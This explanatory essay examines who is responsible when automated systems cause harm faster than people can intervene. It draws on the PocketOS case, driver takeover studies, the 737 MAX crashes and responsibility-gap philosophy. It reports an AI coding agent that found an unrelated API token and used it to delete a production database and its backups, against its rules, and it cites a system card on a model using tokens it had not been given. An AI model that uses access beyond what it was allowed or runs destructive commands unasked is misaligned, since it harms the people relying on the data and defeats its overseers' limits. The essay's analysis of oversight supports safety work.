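# Responsibility for machines that act before a human can intervene

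## The problem of a machine that finishes before anyone can stop it

Some automated systems can begin and complete a harmful act before anyone has time to notice it, understand it and step in. Automatic trading programs have worked this fast for decades, and AI agents now do too. AI agents are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by running commands and calling on other software. Such systems raise the questions, for both moral philosophy and law, of who is responsible for a harm that nobody could have interrupted, and when the people who build or use a system should make it wait for human judgement.

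### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the date and the outline. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI developer Anthropic. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

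The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a fuller account on X the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes away from real customers. Its login details did not work, so it searched for others and found an API token, a string of characters that serves as a key when one program sends commands to another, in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised every other operation, including deleting whole storage volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume. The volume held the live data, and Railway's system carried out the command without asking anyone to confirm it. This also deleted the backups stored in the same volume. Crane wrote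 that the command took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.

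Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered, according to Farrant. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. That figure leaves out the day or more Crane had already spent waiting for an answer. Railway had kept separate off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Accounts from the first days omit this, as does the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor.

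Crane is the only source for much of the story: the staging job, the token's original purpose, the unrelated file, what customers went through on Saturday and the nine-second figure. That figure covers only the deletion command. The agent searched for a token first, and somebody watching the screen might have caught that. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the deletion ran at once. But it contradicts Crane on a point that matters for blame, his claim that nobody could limit a Railway token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, though he conceded that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

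When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a so-called confession listing the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane confirmed that rules of this kind were in place. But as Live Science pointed out in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and in the conversation. The list is therefore poor evidence of what led to the command.

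Crane blamed Cursor, whose makers had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and he blamed Railway more, for letting one unconfirmed command wipe a volume. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, as quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also partly blamed a decision to give the agent access to production. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything. Crane put off the question of the model developer's responsibility, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

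The AI Incident Database separates developers, who build a system, from deployers, who decide to use it in a given setting. It lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It also lists PocketOS among those harmed. Railway appears only through its API, under the systems involved, which seems generous to Railway given what it has since changed.

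### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded and named cybernetics, the study of control and communication, described this kind of case more than sixty years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He granted that humans can eventually understand any machine, but argued that it may finish its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, which is too late for criticism to prevent anything. His example was a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time the driver reacts.

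Slow reactions are only part of the problem. Wiener argued that human action depends on feedback, so a person with a working off switch may still not know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their bodies. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

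A machine is too fast when it acts faster than news of its actions can reach someone who could respond, which is why Wiener wrote of two time scales that do not gear together. A bottle factory is slow by the standards of a computer, but a six-month glut of bottles is an example of the same problem as a nine-second deletion.

He advised that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", its users had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The PocketOS case suggests that this advice is sound but not sufficient. The agent had a harmless job, and its instructions ruled out destructive commands, but a step it took while doing that job caused the damage. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems that carry out its commands have to enforce the limits.

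The deletion was fast, but for the stored data it turned out to be revocable, because there were copies that Crane did not know about. Only one of Wiener's two adjectives therefore applied to the data loss. The intervention window is the time between the first signal a person could notice and the moment the harm can no longer be prevented, and its length depended on the harm. It stayed open for days for permanent loss of the data, but for the disruption on Saturday morning it had in effect closed by the time Crane found out, since nobody at PocketOS could restore the records in time.

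### What "responsible" can mean

Wiener called this a moral problem but did not work out who should answer for such harm. The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several senses, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in the others.

The thinnest kind of responsibility is *causal responsibility*, which is having contributed to an outcome. The agent contributed by sending the command, Crane by storing the token, and Railway by designing its API as it did. Storms and faulty brakes have causal responsibility too, so it does little to establish blame. *Blameworthiness* is being a fitting target of blame or resentment because of some fault. Crane is blameworthy if it was careless to leave such a powerful token where an agent could find it. Railway is blameworthy if it was careless to give customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but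 no such delay when a program sent the same command.

A person is *answerable* for their conduct if others can justifiably demand that they explain and justify it, whether or not they were at fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a strict version, on which someone who sets an agent to work owes such an explanation because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. On that view, Crane owed the rental firms an explanation even if he had done everything a sensible founder would do. The agent's list of broken rules could not replace his explanation, because the firms were complaining about choices that people had made.

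*Liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. People can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake, and can also escape liability when they are to blame. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Any claim would probably depend on what the parties could have expected, because legal responsibility for the failure of machines depends on foreseeability and the precautions taken, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

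These notions mostly concern something that has already happened. A *prospective obligation* is a duty, usually attached to a role, to guard against a type of harm before it occurs. A company that stores other people's data plausibly has a duty to have some safeguard against a stray command destroying all of it. A company whose records other businesses depend on plausibly has a duty to keep a copy somewhere else. People are often blameworthy after a harm because they failed in such a duty, so much of the argument over PocketOS is about who had which duty on 23 April.

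### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly attach two conditions to blame. The control condition requires that the person could have affected what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or at least should have known, what they were doing and what might result. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who treated force and ignorance as the two things that make an act involuntary.

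Going by Crane's account, no human met either condition during the nine seconds. If only those seconds counted, the deletion could be what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible though no one meets the conditions. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys how the idea has developed since. But several people had plenty of control before the nine seconds began. Crane could have kept the token elsewhere, and Railway could have required a confirmation.

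Knowledge is the harder condition. Crane wrote that he had no idea the token could delete anything, but he was not the first to lose data this way. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. This type of accident had been public for nine months when Crane lost his data.

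Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, describes two cases from internal use in which the model came across an access token and used it without asking. In one of them, the token belonged to a different user. The PocketOS incident began in nearly the same way. The *System Card* also reports that the model was more consistently cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor in a new set of over a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes, as happened at PocketOS. Anthropic therefore had evidence that the model would sometimes use credentials it had not been given, but also that it was less likely than the older model to do something ruinous. Whether that amounts to culpable knowledge depends on how low the remaining risk was, which a comparison with an older model does not establish.

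Blame here depends largely on how specifically a person must have foreseen the harm. Nobody predicted that this agent would delete this volume on this Friday, and if blame requires that, hardly anyone who deploys an agent will ever be blameworthy. If foreseeing the type of harm is enough, most of the parties to the PocketOS case are hard to excuse, and later deployers even more so, because they had more warning. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026), for example, reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues instead that rules which presuppose foresight may become unworkable, because autonomy in AI systems weakens people's ability to foresee risks and devise controls. That seems right about particular acts but much less convincing about types of harm.

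### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe human control by the role a person plays in a system's actions. With a human *in the loop*, the system proposes an action and takes it only if a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody is in a position to approve or stop its actions while it runs.

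On paper, PocketOS had the first arrangement, since the rules required an explicit request before any destructive command. But nothing outside the model enforced the rules, and once the command reached Railway's API, the human was out of the loop. Leib reported that Crane told ABC News, "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," and asked what happens when there isn't one.

Baum and colleagues doubt that approval and supervision can simply be restored. Both require identifiable points at which a person can step in, and an agent may produce a stream of small actions with no obvious place to stop. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern afterwards might reveal harm too late to prevent it. They propose adding another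 kind of oversight, in which a person sets rules and limits before the agent starts, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. PocketOS had such a condition on paper, but the agent didn't follow it, which is one of the ways Baum and colleagues say this kind of oversight can fail.

### Two questions about a threshold

A deliberate pause is a halt built into a system so that a person can judge an action before the system carries it out. Discussions of a "threshold" for such a pause conflate a question of fact with a question of norms.

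The speed at which intervention becomes impossible is a factual question. Nobody can prevent the harm by stepping in when the intervention window is shorter than the required intervention time, which is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the system takes to respond. How high the stakes must be before a system is made to wait is a normative question. The answer is the pause threshold, which may also depend on uncertainty or irreversibility.

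Knowing whether a person can stop a machine in time does not settle whether the machine should be made to wait. A spam filter sorts a message faster than anyone could object, but there is little reason to make it wait, because the recipient can retrieve the message. An airbag also works too fast for anyone to interrupt, and although a life is at stake, a pause would defeat its purpose. Wiener's bottle factory was slow enough for anyone to stop, yet its owner badly needed a prompt to check the warehouse.

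Whether a human can intervene in time also depends partly on design. Abdelwahab explained that after the incident, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Agents can act as fast as before, but people now have two days to undo such a deletion instead of no time at all. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so even an hour's delay would probably have been enough for him. He asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. This would block a deletion even if no one were paying attention, whereas a delayed deletion goes ahead unless somebody objects.

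An obvious option is to require a pause before any action that can't be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) draws that lesson from an earlier case, in which a database was deleted during a code freeze and the data was also recovered. It concludes that whether anyone could undo the action mattered more than the instruction given to the agent. The PocketOS case makes this rule harder to apply, because Railway could restore the database but nobody could undo the disruption to the rental firms' Saturday morning. Anyone who wants a pause only before irreversible actions has to decide which of those consequences counts.

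## How long a person needs to intervene

For a person to prevent a harm by stepping in, the required intervention time must fit inside the intervention window:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system response ≤ intervention window

The first four terms cover the time the person takes. System response is the delay between the person's action and its effect, such as the time brakes take to engage.

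### A worked example

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver reads. An alarm sounds seven seconds before the car would hit a lorry that has broken down in its lane. The car covers 33.3 metres a second, so the lorry is 233 metres away. If firm braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 69 metres to stop. The brakes must be working fully by the time the car has covered 164 metres, so the intervention window is 4.9 seconds.

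| Term | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The driver hears the alarm and looks up | 0.6 |
| Understanding | The driver sees that the lorry is not moving | 0.9 |
| Deciding | The driver chooses to brake rather than swerve | 0.5 |
| Acting | The driver finds the pedal and presses it | 0.9 |
| System response | The brakes reach full force | 0.3 |
| Required intervention time | | 3.2 |

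The driver has 1.7 seconds to spare, and the car stops 57 metres short of the lorry. The split between the terms is invented, but the four human terms add up to 2.9 seconds, the average that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists for an experiment with the same speed and seven-second warning.

If the alarm sounds five seconds before impact, the window shrinks to 2.9 seconds. A driver who still needs 3.2 seconds cannot avoid the lorry, but hits it at about 44 km/h instead of 120. A person who fails the condition may therefore still be able to reduce a harm they cannot prevent.

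The sum also doesn't account for overlap between the stages. Drivers reach for the brake, for example, while still working out what is wrong.

### Drivers taking over from automation

Many studies of partly automated cars have measured how long drivers take to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the alarm, or from the event itself if there was no alarm, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary more widely, because each of those figures is an average for a group.

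The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds, presumably because nothing forced them to hurry. Across the studies, drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Takeover times therefore reflect motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two. Whether a person could have intervened depends only on ability, so an average from unhurried drivers overstates the time needed. However, Liang and colleagues report that tight deadlines make drivers take over faster but drive worse afterwards.

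Some of the other effects are large compared with an average of under three seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the second time, which is worrying because a real emergency is often a driver's first. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alarm they could hear or feel than to one they could only see. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

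Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, calculate an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, so the absolute times measured in simulators may not apply on the road. For anyone designing a warning, the distribution's long tail of slow responses matters more, because a system that allows only the average time will leave many drivers without enough.

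Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for many of them. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compare, the recommended warning exceeded the takeover time by six seconds on average, while the takeover took only 2.65 seconds. The six-second gap probably reflects the design of the experiments as much as the needs of drivers, because in eight of the ten studies behind that figure, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. A longer warning is not always better, because drivers may dismiss a very early one as a false alarm.

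Taking control does not immediately remove the danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, mostly from cars whose drivers had to supervise them throughout. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the cars came closer to colliding in the five seconds after the switch than in the five before, as measured by the time left until impact at their current speeds. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The time a driver takes to resume control is therefore only part of the time needed to prevent a crash. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, since a gap that is already closing takes time to stop closing whoever is in control.

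Wang and Zhou also cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers without an emergency. Driving also favours quick intervention, because drivers look at a familiar scene and choose between a few well-practised actions. Someone supervising a coding agent may have to read an unfamiliar command and work out what it would delete. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is more than three times the average takeover time but would be very little time to assess such a command.

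### Attention and deference

Participants in a takeover experiment can guess that an alarm is coming, but a person who watches a reliable system at work may wait weeks for anything to go wrong. Attention declines during long monitoring, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason why people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) similarly argues that people get bored, and that systems that run by themselves but still need supervision are often the most dangerous.

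Both works summarise earlier research, and neither gives the effect in seconds. In the meta-analysis, drivers whose eyes were closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do, which gives a rough idea of one extreme, although few studies tested this. But those drivers had something to rouse them. Without an alarm, an inattentive supervisor may not notice the problem at all, however long the intervention window is.

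*Automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, mainly affects understanding and deciding. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that continues until the supervisor has enough evidence to justify stepping in. If that is right, a supervisor who trusts the system will need more evidence before overruling it, and so will take longer to intervene.

The bias can also make a supervisor look fast, because someone who approves whatever the machine proposes skips the work of understanding it. Quick approvals are therefore weak evidence that a person had enough time to judge, especially where productivity targets reward accepting outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues warn. They add that explanations from the system do not guarantee that supervisors understand it, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. If that expertise erodes,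 supervisors will need more time to intervene as the years pass, even if the machine stays the same.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of someone who resisted the pull to trust the machine. In 1983 he judged a computer's warning of a nuclear attack to be a false alarm. He had 30 minutes to decide, by the Carnegie Council's account, and knew enough about the system's limits to doubt it.

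### Four seconds on the 737 MAX

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it badly misjudged how quickly pilots would respond to a fault. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. To stop MCAS altogether, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

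Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation within four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee, whose Democratic majority investigated the aircraft's approval. ThePrint divides this into one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) and other accounts of the Indonesian investigation give three seconds, probably because they count only the reaction time.

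Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this class determined how strict the safety requirements for the design were. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor or the warnings that such a sensor would set off.

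The real crews faced those warnings all at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. As the nose went down, the column became harder to pull. The crews had to work out which of several emergency checklists to follow first. The Indonesian investigators, as quoted by AirInsight, found that the Lion Air pilots reacted to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS itself, and considered their longer response time understandable.

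A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and halt MCAS, ThePrint reported, and they landed safely. The crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 activations over about six minutes, but they only partly countered the last few and never halted the system. The Ethiopian crew apparently did use the cutout switches, but by then MCAS had left the aircraft so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that about half a minute before impact the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS activated again.

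The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had several minutes to intervene, partly because they countered MCAS each time it pushed the nose down. The Lion Air crew ran out of time while still trying to understand the problem, a stage for which the safety assessment had allowed about a second. The Ethiopian crew got as far as switching MCAS off, but this did not undo the changes it had already made.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would take "immediate" action. Boeing had taken this assumption from official guidance, and the NTSB did not express it in seconds. Pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB wrote that Boeing "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect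 of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' conduct. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to make manufacturers consider every alert a fault could cause, and to develop validated ways of checking assumptions about pilots.

The House committee quotes a review by several aviation authorities that found no studies to support the figures in the FAA's guidance for how fast pilots recognise a fault and react. Boeing's own simulator tests in 2012 provided some evidence against the assumption. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Two pilots are too few to show how response times are distributed, but the slower response showed that four seconds was not a safe upper limit. The committee found six internal Boeing documents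 from 2015 to 2018 that mentioned the slow response, and no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. CBS News reported that Boeing later acknowledged its assumptions about response time were wrong.

The FAA made a similar mistake after the first crash. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told a hearing that the agency had concluded 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react within ten seconds. This allowed more time than four seconds, but it was still a guess about how people would act under pressure, and the aircraft kept flying until after the second crash.

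### Four ways of being too late

A machine's speed, which people often blame, is only one reason a person may intervene too late. The 737 MAX crews had minutes to act and an off switch that worked. A person can be too late in at least four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest reason a person cannot intervene in time is that a single act is too fast. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give the example of a driver who has no time to react when a partly automated car reaches a situation it cannot handle. Even an attentive and competent person would need more time to intervene than is available.

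A person can have time to intervene in any one act but not in all of them. Abbink and colleagues note that automated decision-making can involve too much data for people to monitor. Suppose an agent sends 40 messages an hour and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one. Each hour of messages then takes 80 minutes to check, so the backlog grows by 20 minutes an hour. If a mistaken message does its damage within ten minutes, then after about half an hour the supervisor will reach every new one too late. The supervisor can avoid the backlog by checking faster, but would then give each message less thought.

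The Carnegie Council essay warns that network delays add to the risk when the supervisor is somewhere else. The signal reaches the supervisor late, and the command to stop takes time to travel back. If the driver in the worked example were in a remote control room, with a delay of one second each way, the window would shrink from 4.9 to 3.9 seconds and the required time would grow from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. With the same reactions, the driver could no longer avoid the lorry.

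Finally, the harm may be visible only across many decisions. A hiring system might reject slightly too many older applicants, with a plausible reason in every case. A supervisor could spend an hour on each rejection without seeing anything wrong, and by the time the statistics reveal the bias, many people have already missed out on a job. Gaube and colleagues point out that some warning signs emerge only in aggregate, which is why unfair treatment of groups calls for monitoring over days or weeks.

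A stop button does almost nothing against a single fast act, though it can prevent a second one. It is more useful when a system acts too often for a supervisor to keep up, because the supervisor can halt everything at once. But this also halts what the system was doing well, and the button does not help to find the mistakes. When signals are delayed, the button works only if enough time remains after the signal has travelled to the supervisor and back. With such delays, it would be better to put the button next to the machine, or to have the machine stop by itself when the connection becomes slow.

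A stop button is most misleading when the harm lies in a pattern of decisions. People have plenty of time to press it, and pressing it will prevent further harm, but nobody has a reason to press it until much of the harm has happened. This is Wiener's problem of a working off switch that nobody knows when to use. The remedy is better measurement, such as comparing rejection rates every week, rather than faster reactions.

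### Where time enters the conditions for oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields, gives a more general account of what a supervisor needs. It sets out three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. Time affects all five, though the researchers do not present their account as a theory of time.

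Monitoring first requires *information availability*, which means that the relevant cues must reach the supervisor. Gaube and colleagues include the delay between a cue and the failure it warns of, which largely determines how long the supervisor has to intervene. *Information detection* means that the supervisor can pick out those cues. They mention two obstacles to this, cues that appear too briefly and lapses of attention. *Information interpretation* means that the supervisor must judge correctly what the cues mean. They say little about time at this stage, even though it is where the Lion Air crew got stuck. This stage also probably varies most from one task to another.

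To intervene, a supervisor needs *oversight capability*, which covers authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation. Where several people share the job, it also covers coordination, and every call to a colleague or wait for permission adds to the time needed to act. The last condition is *intervention feasibility*, meaning that a suitable intervention is available and practical in the circumstances. Time affects this condition most directly, since Gaube and colleagues list how often supervisors must intervene, how long each intervention takes, how urgent it is and the consequences of delay. The frequency of interventions matters as much as their length, as the example of the supervisor with 40 messages an hour shows.

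They also distinguish three layers of oversight. In *real-time oversight*, people halt or correct individual outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. In *systemic oversight*, people such as developers watch many outputs together and redesign or retrain the system. For example, a designer might notice that the system's accuracy has drifted over many reports. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. The time sum applies most directly to real-time oversight. Harm that shows only in a pattern is mainly handled by systemic oversight, which can prevent later cases but usually not the ones that revealed the problem.

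The framework is a checklist, and it sets no minimum time for any task. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed gaps. In the hiring case, for example, two supervisors might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the checklist can help people think through an arrangement, but not that satisfying it reduces harm. An organisation could satisfy all five items and still repeat Boeing's mistake unless it also measured how long its supervisors take to respond when several things go wrong at once.

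Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact. For such systems, they suggest setting guardrails before deployment, much as Baum and colleagues do. They also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

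## The argument that no one is responsible

It seems unfair to blame people for a harm they had no time to prevent. Some philosophers go further and argue that when a machine acts on its own, there may be nobody to blame at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. When the machine acted, no human had that control or that knowledge.
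3. The machine cannot be to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame.

A responsibility gap exists only if no one is to blame for a harm and someone ought to be. When lightning burns down a house, for example, no one is to blame, but few people think that someone ought to be.

Premise 2 is about the moment when the machine acted, but premise 1 is not about any particular moment. The conclusion follows only if responsibility requires control and knowledge when the machine acted, and not just earlier, when people built it or switched it on. Much of the dispute is about whether responsibility requires this.

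### Matthias's learning machines

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, usually in a manual. Operators who use the machine as specified accept responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer remains responsible if the machine behaves differently. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

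Operators with less control bear less responsibility. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm reduces visibility, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds that this was an accident for which neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and that society bears the cost.

This could happen even to a slow vehicle. A picture of the hole is 20 minutes old when the technician sees it, and the command to stop takes another 20 minutes to arrive. If the camera first shows the hole from ten metres away, a technician who reacts instantly can save the vehicle only if it is moving at less than 25 centimetres a minute. But the technician presumably knew about the delay and the storm, so whether anyone was at fault depends on why the vehicle was moving at all. Matthias simply assumes that nobody was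 at fault.

He does not count this accident as a responsibility gap. He finds a gap when he changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns which kinds of terrain are hard to cross. When it falls into a hole again, the operator has given no command, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another of his examples, a learning lift system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted this particular wait.

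Matthias argues that a system that uses reinforcement learning while in use will unavoidably make errors, because it improves by trial and error. Its developers therefore cannot remove every error in advance, whereas conventional programmers can at least try to.

He mentions speed only in his conclusion, where he lists reasons why a human may be unable to supervise a machine. The machine may have better information than the operator. It may also work too fast, with too many variables, for anyone to control it in real time, as when a computer runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. In his argument, learning makes the machine's behaviour hard to foresee, and speed is one reason a supervisor can't make up for that.

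Two important points appear only in his footnotes. In one, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. In the other, he dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but blame does not usually require certainty about what will happen. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred cannot say which patient will die, but knows enough to need a good reason for operating.

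### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) describes a far worse harm. An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has made no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify the killing. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when a machine does it.

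Sparrow starts with the programmers. Blaming them is fair if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. He also thinks that an autonomous system can, by its nature, make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

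The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for the people the shells kill, even when they land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for any weapon that is merely unpredictable, but thinks it fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. He concedes that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. This is a serious weakness, since that sense of "could" is his only basis for distinguishing the robot from a very unreliable shell.

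The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it can be responsible only if it is a fitting target of punishment, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The suffering must also matter morally, so that we would owe the machine something if we punished it by mistake. If machines ever met this standard, losing them in battle would be as bad as losing human soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building them.

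Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that nobody is responsible when the weapons kill civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case. An officer who gives a child a weapon knows that terrible things may follow and that he will be unable to control them, and most people would hold him responsible for the deaths. This seems the more natural reading, since the officer could hardly defend himself by saying he had little control over the children he armed.

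Sparrow thinks that using such weapons would be wrong because respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept a "blank check" of responsibility for whatever the machine does. This probably cannot create blame, since a general who carelessly approved a dangerous weapon is already to blame, and a careful one does not become guilty by volunteering.

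Sparrow also predicts that in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, decisions will often have to be made faster than a human can make them, which will put armies under pressure to stop requiring human approval. He does not base his argument that no one would be responsible on this lack of time. He says that weapons such as cruise missiles, which are also fast, raise no new ethical questions.

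### Separating speed from unpredictability

Fast machines are often unpredictable too, so it is hard to tell which property makes responsibility difficult to assign. Examples of each combination of speed and predictability help separate the two.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A spring gun, rigged to fire when someone opens a door | A coding agent that deletes a live database in nine seconds |
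| **Slow** | A pump on a timer that floods a neighbour's cellar over a weekend | A hiring system that gradually learns to reject older applicants |

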